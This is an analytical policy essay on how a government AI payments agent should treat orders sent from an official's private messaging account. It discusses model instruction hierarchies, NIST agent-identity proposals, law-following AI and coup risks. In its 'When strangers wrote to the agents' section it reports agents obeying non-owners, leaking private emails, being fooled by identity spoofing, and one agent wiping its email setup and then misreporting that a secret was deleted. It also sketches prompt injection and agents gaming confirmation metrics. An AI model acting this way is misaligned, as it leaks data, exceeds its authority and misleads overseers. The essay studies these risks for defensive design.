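All this depends on the builder putting text in the right place. OpenAI lets builders use the user role for data besides what end users type. If a builder copies every incoming email into a user message as plain text, everyone who writes to that mailbox gets the authority of a user. OpenAI's format lets builders mark text as untrusted, but they have to do this themselves.

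The agent also needs to work out what an instruction means. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling the effects of its actions. The secretary told the agent to wait "until you hear from me" but left out an important detail, how she would get in touch. An agent that accepted the hold from a private address might also accept the release from one, which would send out money that may be hard to get back.

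OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A department can learn the company's aims from the document, but would have to test the agent to see how it behaves.

### Anthropic's principals

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists three kinds of principal that Claude takes instructions from: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the people who use those products. In the harbor-grant example, the department is the operator and the grants chief is a user.

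When a user shares an email or a document that contains instructions, Claude should treat those instructions as information, not commands. It should consider the secretary's request for a hold, then decide what to do based on what the department and the grants chief have asked of it.

Both companies would therefore have the agent read the secretary's email without obeying it. OpenAI relies heavily on ranking the sources of instructions, while Anthropic puts more weight on judgment and hopes that Claude will usually understand its situation well enough that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself". OpenAI also relies on some judgment, since it tells its models to disregard an instruction that they suspect is a mistake.

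Judgment would help an agent interpret the secretary's text about the pile drivers, which a literal-minded reader could take for an order. It is less useful when a department has to explain to an auditor why a payment stopped, because the auditor could use the log to check whether the agent followed a rule, but would find it much harder to check whether the agent had weighed everything sensibly.

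### No level for a cabinet secretary

Neither OpenAI's levels nor Anthropic's principals include a category for public office. Both companies sort people by whether they built the application, are using it, or only wrote something the model read. This makes sense for companies that sell the same model to businesses and governments, and a model that obeyed anyone who claimed to be a minister would be very easy to abuse. But this approach can produce odd results inside a government department.

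If the secretary logs in to the agent, she is a user, with the same authority over it as the most junior clerk. OpenAI's models are supposed to follow the later of two conflicting instructions at the same level, so if she and the clerk shared a conversation with the agent, the clerk could cancel her hold with a later message. The agent would give her instructions about the department's grants more weight than the clerk's only if somebody had written her authority over grants into its standing instructions.

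The contractor who writes those instructions outranks them both. This can be reasonable. If the instructions tell the agent never to touch the independent board's grants, for example, they only stop the secretary from doing something the law already forbids. But a contractor can also get the law wrong. The secretary couldn't fix the mistake by correcting the agent in conversation, and would have to get someone to change its instructions.

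The model can't verify for itself who is giving it instructions. OpenAI points out that in an application built by another company, the model can't determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer, let alone who that user is. If the department wants the agent to account for the fact that a user is the Secretary, or that last month's secretary has left, the department's login system has to supply that information.

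### When strangers wrote to the agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents treat people who have no right to instruct them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to email, chat, files and other tools. They had their own email accounts and used Discord, a group-chat service. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and everyone else was a "non-owner". For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

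The agents did most of what non-owners asked. Mira and Doug ran commands, moved files and disclosed file contents at the request of a researcher who was not their owner. Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him, and then the contents of nine emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but handed over the whole email, including the number, when asked for the email itself.

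The agents refused some requests, including ones to hand over their own configuration files and to help fake an email. They also resisted some attempts to manipulate them. When a non-owner asked one agent, Doug, to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug became suspicious and declined, but it gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

Shapira and colleagues found that the agents would carry out any request that didn't look harmful, no matter who made it. In effect, the agents judged the request and paid little attention to whether the person had the right to make it. An order to hold a grant payment would easily pass that test. Holding a payment looks cautious, even though the harbor authority may need the money to pay its contractor.

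The AI agent Ash made its worst mistake after asking for confirmation. A researcher who was not its owner had emailed it a secret and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, and the alternatives it raised included resetting its entire email setup. She approved the reset and did so again when Ash double-checked, so Ash wiped the setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The email was still on the provider's server, even though Ash had reported that the secret was gone.

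Ash had checked with the person who made the request, who had no authority over the account. Clinton similarly replied to a suspicious email to ask whether it was genuine. The agents had a better option, since they could raise a doubtful email with their owners on Discord, and sometimes they did.

In one of the eleven main cases that Shapira and colleagues studied, somebody impersonated an agent's owner. They list vulnerability to "identity spoofing" among their findings and warn against mistaking the identity an account displays for verified authority.

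The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example, so their results don't measure how often agents fail. A separate set of security tests, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), found that requests presented as compliance requirements made up 54 percent of successful direct attacks. This figure doesn't tell us how often agents obeyed such requests. It is still a bad sign for a government agent, since departments receive real compliance notices all the time and can't simply tell an agent to distrust them.

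### How far the results apply to government

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had far more freedom than a sensible department would allow. They could run any command on their own machines, with no restrictions on which tools they used. The software was at an early stage and often broke, and the people writing to the agents were experts looking for weaknesses. A payments agent that could only look up grants and place holds could not wipe an email system. Newer models may also be better at telling an owner from a stranger.

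The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, which OpenClaw keeps in files and shows to the model on every run. A request that arrived by chat could therefore end up among those instructions, where it would look as if the owner had written it. A department can prevent this by storing the instructions where the agent can't change them.

The experiment was in another respect easier than government work, because each agent had only one owner to recognize. The secretary, the grants chief, the finance office and the contractor may all properly instruct the harbor-grant agent, but on different matters. If an agent often fails to distinguish its owner from everyone else, a department shouldn't expect it to keep track of who may instruct it on which matters from a description in its instructions.

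### What NIST proposes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. agency, develops technical standards, including guidelines on digital identity. In February 2026, it published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents.

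The draft consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove it has authority for a particular action, how systems should handle an agent acting on someone's behalf, and how to trace an agent's actions back to the person who authorized them. They also ask how to prevent prompt injection, in which someone gets an agent to follow unauthorized instructions, for example by planting them in material the agent will read.

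One of their proposals is for systems to track where prompts and other data came from, so that the source can inform decisions about what the agent may do. With such tracking, the department's software could detect that the request for a hold in the secretary's email came from an outside address, even if the agent's notes no longer mentioned that address.

Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, two of the draft's four writers, later wrote NIST's *Back to the Future*, which draws on the public's comments. They criticize the common habit of giving an agent a person's password, because nobody can then tell which of them took an action. They want each agent to have its own identity and login, tied to the user or system that operates it, with narrow permissions that expire quickly.

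Much of the technology exists. OAuth 2.0, a standard that many websites use, lets a person grant a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that it presents as proof of permission. An extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the permission be much more specific. Developers are also working on "transaction tokens", which would carry the details of a permission from one system to the next.

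In the department, the grants chief might log in and ask the agent to hold the June harbor payment. The login system would then issue a token that lets this agent, acting for the grants chief, place a hold on that one payment within the next ten minutes. The payment system would check the token before doing anything. An email can't produce a token, so a forged order could fool the model completely without stopping the payment. This solves the confused deputy problem, but only if the department hasn't also given the agent a permanent right to hold any payment.

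A token is good evidence of who asked and what the department's software allows that person to do, but the software may not match the law. If somebody has wrongly listed the independent board's grant among those the secretary controls, the system will issue her a valid token for it. Booth and colleagues write about organizations in general and don't discuss how to turn the powers of a public office into permissions, so the department's lawyers would have to help with that.

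Fisher and Galluzzo are also wary of relying too much on human approval. People who get constant requests to approve an agent's actions start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit the same weakness by sending someone repeated login requests until they accept one. One remedy under development is for a person to approve a plan in advance, so that the agent asks less often.

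Companies broadly support this direction. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), respondents to a separate NIST inquiry agreed that the agency's digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Filings from companies such as Okta and Cloudflare favored verifiable credentials for each agent, limited permissions, and a way to withdraw them as fast as software can act. Okta sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in this approach, but fast withdrawal is still useful when a forged email can lead an agent to stop a payment within a second.

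NIST's project is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the February draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments in mid-November. The NCCoE is the NIST center running the project, and "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's new term for AI. NIST plans to finish with a practical guide based on systems it has built and tried in its own laboratories.

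The project will at first cover only agents inside an organization, which can control the logins. Fisher and Galluzzo consider consumer accounts harder, because an outside organization has little control over them and may not be able to tell a person from an agent using that person's password. The secretary may have given an AI assistant on her phone access to her personal email. If the assistant misread her complaint about the pile drivers and wrote to the department on her behalf, the message would come from her real account with a valid signature, and she might not know about it.

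## Whether a government AI should act on a message from a personal account

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to read a message like the secretary's without obeying it. A department that builds an agent on one of those models can tell it to obey such messages, so the department has to choose a policy, preferably before the first one arrives.

Suppose the secretary's private Signal account sends the payments agent a bigger order than the one about the June payment: "Stop all payments under the harbor program until you hear from me." The agent could ignore the message, or treat it as information and check with her through an official channel. It could obey once it was certain she had sent it. Or it could obey some messages and question others, depending on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

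### Ignoring private accounts

Ignoring the message is the easiest policy to write down and to audit. The agent takes instructions only from people who have logged in through the department's sign-on page, and the payment system rejects everything else. An impostor gains nothing by copying the secretary's name or stealing her Signal account. The secretary can log in and give the same order in a minute or two, and the department gets its record without relying on her to forward anything. A flat rule also protects the technicians who run the agent, because an aide has less reason to call them asking for an exception if they have no power to make one.

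The Pentagon and the Scottish Government bar staff from using outside messaging apps for work, which implies something like this policy, but their rules cover the people who send messages and not the software that receives them. OpenAI's default for its models is closer to this policy.

But a message can matter even when it isn't a valid order. The secretary may have just learned that thieves changed the bank details of the program's payees, and have only her own phone with her. An agent that discards her text will send the money to the thieves. If an impostor wrote the text, the department would want to know that somebody is pretending to be its secretary. Either way, a clerk who received it would at least mention it to someone.

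### Treating the message as information

An agent can use a private message as information without giving it any authority. It could tell the grants chief about the text and ask about it through the secretary's department account or the duty officer in her office. The FBI gives the public similar advice about messages from senior officials, and Anthropic's rules for Claude support a similar approach. Judge Walton took this approach to Trump's declassification tweets when he demanded an answer from someone who had asked the President.

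The agent should find out whether the Secretary sent the message, whether she is giving the order in her official role, and what the order covers. It could ask, "Are you ordering this as Secretary, and does it cover the payments already approved for Friday?" Asking "Did you send this?" would only confirm her identity. The agent should take her contact details from the department's directory, never from the message. It shouldn't ask on Signal, where a thief might answer.

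When she replies from her department account, the agent acts on that reply. The Signal message only prompts the question, so the agent never has to decide how far to trust it. The drawbacks are delay and the nuisance of answering questions all day, and a secretary who gets twenty of them will start approving them without reading them.

### Obeying once the sender is certain

Some defenders of presidential power would see no reason for a government AI to hold a genuine order from the President until he logs in to an official account. Article II of the U.S. Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the President. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory conclude that he may direct everyone else who exercises that power. The American Constitution Society's *A Unitary Executive on Steroids Threatens to Crush the Constitution* (2025), which is hostile to the theory, quotes supporters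 who call the president "the ultimate policy maker, with all others subordinate to him." On this view, as the Federalist Society's *Does Collective Bargaining Violate Article II?* puts it, he is more or less the executive branch in person.

If they are right, the President's decision matters, and the channel is only evidence of what he decided. If it is already certain that he wrote an instruction, having the agent send him to a login page would add nothing. The Justice Department's 2000 opinion that a directive's force doesn't depend on its form supports this.

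The unitary executive theory, which holds that the President should control the executive branch, is a respectable position. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) traces its scholarly defense through articles that Saikrishna Prakash wrote with Steven Calabresi in 1994 and with Aditya Bamzai in 2023. Opponents, sometimes called executive pluralists, think Congress may shield some officials from the President's direction, but Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a Supreme Court that has moved steadily toward the unitary view over the past 15 years. Since writing those articles, Prakash has warned about the growth of executive power and a culture of presidential lawlessness. Accepting the theory doesn't commit anyone to obeying every text message a president sends.

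It also gives the secretary little support. Sunstein (2025) explains in *The Dubious Theory Behind Trump's Power Grab* that the theory places executive power in a single person who controls the other high-level officials. The secretary is one of those officials. Her powers come from statutes, and she uses them under the President's supervision. Someone who took the theory seriously would want the agent to check that her order didn't conflict with the President's instructions.

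AI could make this kind of presidential control much easier. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that civil servants owe much of their independence to the practical impossibility of governing millions of people. An AI system could act as the President's "cognitive proxy" and apply his preferences to decisions throughout the government. Rozenshtein considers this dangerous, and he and two other legal scholars repeated the warning in a May 2026 Lawfare article, adding that much of what they fear is possible with existing AI. In Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Jack Goldsmith discuss a presidential "oracle" that agencies would consult. DiNapoli (2026) replied to Rozenshtein that a model centered on the Oval Office could also change how the government makes decisions and keeps records.

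An oracle would make it harder to tell an order from a preference. It would have to learn the President's wishes, and his posts and texts would be an obvious source. An agent consulting the oracle might end the harbor program because the President had often complained about harbors, even though he had never decided to end the program.

### Deciding by the stakes

People already treat informal instructions differently depending on how much harm a mistake would do. When Michael Waltz asked the Yemen group for the names of staff contacts, its members replied, but the orders to launch aircraft went through the military's own channels. A department could set its agent's permissions the same way. In response to a text, the agent might draft an order for the secretary to sign, or pause payments for an hour. It would require an official login before releasing money, cancelling a grant or deleting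 a file.

Sending out information belongs with those last three, although it looks harmless. If the agent texts an impostor the list of payees and their bank details, nobody can get the list back.

The British guidance implies a version of this policy, because it allows more on a private phone when the information is minor. OpenAI also tells its models to control the effects of their actions. The best reason for deciding by the stakes is that officials will answer more carefully if the agent asks only about serious matters. But somebody has to sort the acts beforehand, which is hard because an otherwise harmless pause may be ruinous on the day a contractor pays its workers.

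### What it costs to check

Some of this is arithmetic. For the order to stop the harbor program, let

- p be the chance that the message is false;
- L be the loss from obeying a false message;
- D be the cost of delay if the message is genuine;
- c be the cost of checking.

If the agent obeys at once, it causes the loss L whenever the message is false, so obeying costs pL on average. If it checks first, it always spends c. It also causes the delay D when the message is genuine, which has a probability of 1 − p. Assuming that a check catches every false message, the agent should confirm when

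pL > (1 − p)D + c.

Say that p is 1 percent. A false stop would cost $50 million, because harbor authorities couldn't pay their contractors, who would walk off the job and sue. Delaying a genuine stop would cost $100,000, and checking takes $1,000 of staff time. The expected cost of obeying at once is then 1 percent of $50 million, or $500,000. The expected cost of checking first is 99 percent of $100,000 plus the $1,000, or $100,000, so the agent should check.

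Now suppose that thieves really have changed the bank details, and that $10 million will go to them while the agent waits for an answer. Checking first costs $9,901,000 on average, while obeying at once still costs $500,000, so the agent should now stop the payments immediately instead of checking first.

The department needs only a rough estimate of p. With the smaller delay cost, checking is worthwhile if more than about one message in 500 is false, and with the larger one, if more than about one in six is. But p depends on the policy, because impostors will send more messages to an agent that is known to obey them.

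The harm a delay would cause matters more. The agent should judge that harm from evidence the sender doesn't control, such as the payment calendar or an alert from the bank. It must not rely on the message, because an impostor will say the request is urgent.

Real checks also miss some false messages. If a check catches only a fraction q of them, the left side of the inequality becomes qpL. In the first example, a check that caught fewer than a fifth of false messages would not be worth making. If a thief has taken over a Signal account, asking the same account to confirm its messages would catch almost none of the false ones.

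The agent can often avoid the choice by pausing the payments, checking with the secretary, and resuming them if she says she didn't write the message. Suppose wrongly pausing them for an hour costs $200,000 in late fees. With a 1 percent chance of a wrongful pause, the average cost is $2,000 in late fees plus $1,000 for the check, or $3,000.

| What the agent does | Average cost if delay costs $100,000 | Average cost if delay costs $10 million |
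| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys at once | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Checks, then obeys | $100,000 | $9,901,000 |
| Pauses, then checks | $3,000 | $3,000 |

Pausing is clearly the better choice here, but only because an hour's pause does so little damage. The pause must expire automatically unless somebody confirms it through an official channel, and another text must not renew it. Otherwise a thief could keep the whole program stopped by texting the agent once an hour.

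### When the sender is certainly the secretary

If p is zero, the left side of the inequality is also zero, and the agent should never check. This follows because a false sender is the only problem the inequality includes. Being certain that the secretary wrote the message satisfies the identity test, but the other three tests remain unresolved.

The secretary may have sent the Signal message at six on a Saturday morning while listening to the pile drivers from her boat, in which case she was probably complaining rather than giving an order. Some of the program's grants may belong to the independent board, which she has no authority over. Procedure may be the biggest problem, because Congress appropriated the money, and under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, withholding it can require the President to send Congress a special message, which the secretary can't send herself.

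Asking her would clear up only the complaint. To catch the other mistakes, the department needs a list in the payment system of the grants she controls, and a lawyer to consult when the list doesn't settle the question. If a genuine order has a 1 percent chance of being unlawful, and the loss is again $50 million, the same arithmetic gives an expected loss of $500,000. That is far more than an hour of legal advice costs, so the advice is worth getting unless delay is very expensive.

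### Agents that follow the law

A more ambitious proposal is to build agents that refuse illegal orders from anyone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law. It contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its principal into trouble. The paper proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. In high-stakes areas, especially government, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. The proposal is meant for agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert, which the harbor agent cannot.

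One of their examples shows why an AI shouldn't follow an order just because it is certain who sent it. In 2032, President Palmer is losing her race for reelection to Senator Stephens, and she would do better against Stephens's running mate. Some of her AI military advisers can pass her orders straight down the chain of command, a system meant for crises in which she can't reach the defense secretary. She secretly uses one of them to order a team of AI agents to assassinate Stephens.

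Palmer is commander in chief and sends the order to kill through a channel that the government built, so neither her identity nor the channel is a reason to refuse it. An agent that checked only who sent the order would carry it out. A law-following agent would refuse, because the killing would be murder even if Palmer herself were immune from prosecution.

An order to stop the harbor program is a harder case because it isn't obviously illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing a judge or getting a pardon. They concede that many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. They also expect that capable agents could consult lawyers in hard cases, which seems right for a payments agent today.

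An agent that follows the law still has to find out whether the secretary or a thief sent the text, because the secretary may lawfully pause some payments and a thief may not. Law-following can therefore supplement a policy on private accounts but can't replace one.

It may also be difficult to build. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that nobody can reduce the behavior of a trained AI system to fixed rules, so calling it law-following by design promises too much. O'Keefe and colleagues partly agree, writing that current training methods give no strong guarantee. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement while missing its purpose. If a department scored its agent on how many orders it confirmed, the agent might count replies from the same Signal account that sent the order as confirmations. The most important limits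 should therefore be built into the payment system, where the agent can't reinterpret them.

### Coups

An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers, police officers and officials to go along with it, and some of them would refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this as an important protection and think that replacing those people with AI henchmen would weaken it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They warn that leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally and would then need nobody's support. They also worry that developers could build in secret loyalties. Their remedies include rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

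An agent that takes orders from a particular phone already has a little of this personal loyalty. If the secretary resigned, the agent would keep obeying her until somebody removed her number, and her successor might not know. An official login ends with the job, and others in the department can see the orders she gives through it. These differences are a good reason to be strict about personal accounts even when no impostor is involved.

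Requiring official channels is only a partial defense against a seizure of power. A president who plans a coup while in office still has every official login, and Palmer gave her order through an official system. The requirement makes such an order harder to hide, but a person or an AI still has to refuse it. Few texts about harbor payments have anything to do with seizing power, but the precaution takes very little effort, since an honest secretary only has to log in.

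### Emergencies

The obvious objection to all this checking is that it may take too long in an emergency. A cyberattack can do its damage in seconds, and the secretary may be somewhere remote with a weak phone signal.

The best reply is to make the official channel fast. A duty officer who answers at any hour and a government phone that the secretary carries would shorten delays for everyone. For the rare case in which official channels are down, the department could copy the Pentagon's narrow emergency exception and let the agent pause payments on instructions from a personal account.

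This works for stopping things but not for sending emergency money, say to a harbor town after a hurricane, because the department might never recover money sent on a false message. A department can approve emergency amounts in advance, in a plan that a duty officer can activate. Beyond those amounts, the agent should wait for an official order, though the wait will sometimes do real harm.

Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force, and he imagines an AI-driven attack that ends within 48 hours while the surveillance set up in response continues. Palmer's AI advisers could transmit her order because somebody had wanted a backup for a crisis. If an agent may obey orders from a private phone in an emergency, that permission should expire, and someone other than the sender should decide whether there is an emergency.

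### Obstructing elected leaders

An elected President chose the secretary, but nobody elected the contractor who wrote the agent's instructions or the company that trained the model. If the agent can hold an order until the order meets the agent's conditions, an unelected programmer gains some of the power to delay that presidents already resent in civil servants. An AI agent could also delay every order in the department at once.

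If the agent asks the secretary to log in and repeat her order, she can do so in a minute, and the agent should then carry it out whether or not its builders approve of harbor policy. The agent would obstruct her if it kept asking for more proof, or refused because it thought the program was valuable. To guard against this, the department could limit how many questions the agent may ask and refer any remaining doubts to a named official.

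Refusing an order as illegal is more contentious. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is a more legitimate reason for refusing than a company's own values, because elected legislatures make it. They cite the anger in 2024 when Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, which many people took as a sign of the company's politics. But the law needs interpreting, and the President can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents that would sometimes reject the President's interpretation. They also worry that a single judge could change how every such agent behaves, and suggest sending those disputes first to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

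A payments agent should refuse only plainly illegal instructions and pass any debatable ones to a department lawyer, who can be questioned and overruled.

### Misuse of official channels

People can lie through an official channel as easily as through a private one. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner for being rude to a guard. The warden forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to withhold the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. The note was in the proper form and appeared to come from the right person, so the pharmacist had no reason to doubt it.

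Their main point is that the prisoner could sue a human warden and would probably be paid, but if an AI agent ran the prison and forged the note, he might have nobody to sue. The agent isn't a legal person, the staff were deceived, and in some states the government is immune.

The pharmacist could have prevented the injury by calling the doctor. So confirming through a second channel is useful for official messages too, if the act is serious and irreversible. For the harbor program, the department might require a second person to approve any stop longer than a day, even when the order comes from the secretary's own login. That would also catch a thief who had stolen her password. Official channels are still the better default, because the department can lock them and search them afterwards.

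### Who may register a private phone

An official who finds the agent annoying can order the department to make it act on messages from her personal phone. Technicians adapted official systems for both Clinton and Hegseth, so the department can't expect its own technicians to refuse a secretary who insists.

She runs the department and can change many of its rules, but she should have to change this one as she would any other, in a signed document that names the account, lists what the agent may do in response to messages from it, and gives an end date. Other people should also have to agree. The chief information officer can check that the account is hers, the records officer can arrange for copies, and the department's lawyers can review the list of actions. Neither the contractor nor the agent should be able to add a number alone. The registration should end automatically when she leaves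 office, and she should have to renew it when she changes phones.

Even then, the government couldn't lock a thief out of the account. A registered phone is therefore suitable for sending the agent a warning or a question, or for asking it to pause briefly, but a message from one shouldn't be enough to release money.

A president is a harder case because nobody in the executive branch outranks him. If the unitary theory is right, he can probably approve his own account by saying so. His staff could still ask him to say it once in a signed directive, so that agencies know which account he means and what to do with its messages.

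### Logging and reporting

The agent should log every instruction that arrives from a private account, including the ones it doesn't follow. The log should contain the full message, the account, the time, any evidence about the sender, and what the agent did. The department should store it where neither the agent nor the secretary can change it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI henchmen with erasable memories would leave investigators less evidence.

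The agent should be more restrained about reporting, since the secretary's office already learns of a message when the agent asks it for confirmation. If she denies sending the message, security staff should know within minutes, because the thief is probably writing to other people too. If she confirms it, she has only used the wrong phone, and a note to the records officer is enough.

If an agent reported every private text to an outside watchdog, officials would soon stop sending it warnings. It should report to the inspector general when anyone asks it to do something plainly illegal, hide an order or delete the log. The inspector general's staff should then read the original messages instead of relying on the agent's summary, because the agent might mistake a joke between the secretary and her grants chief for a conspiracy.
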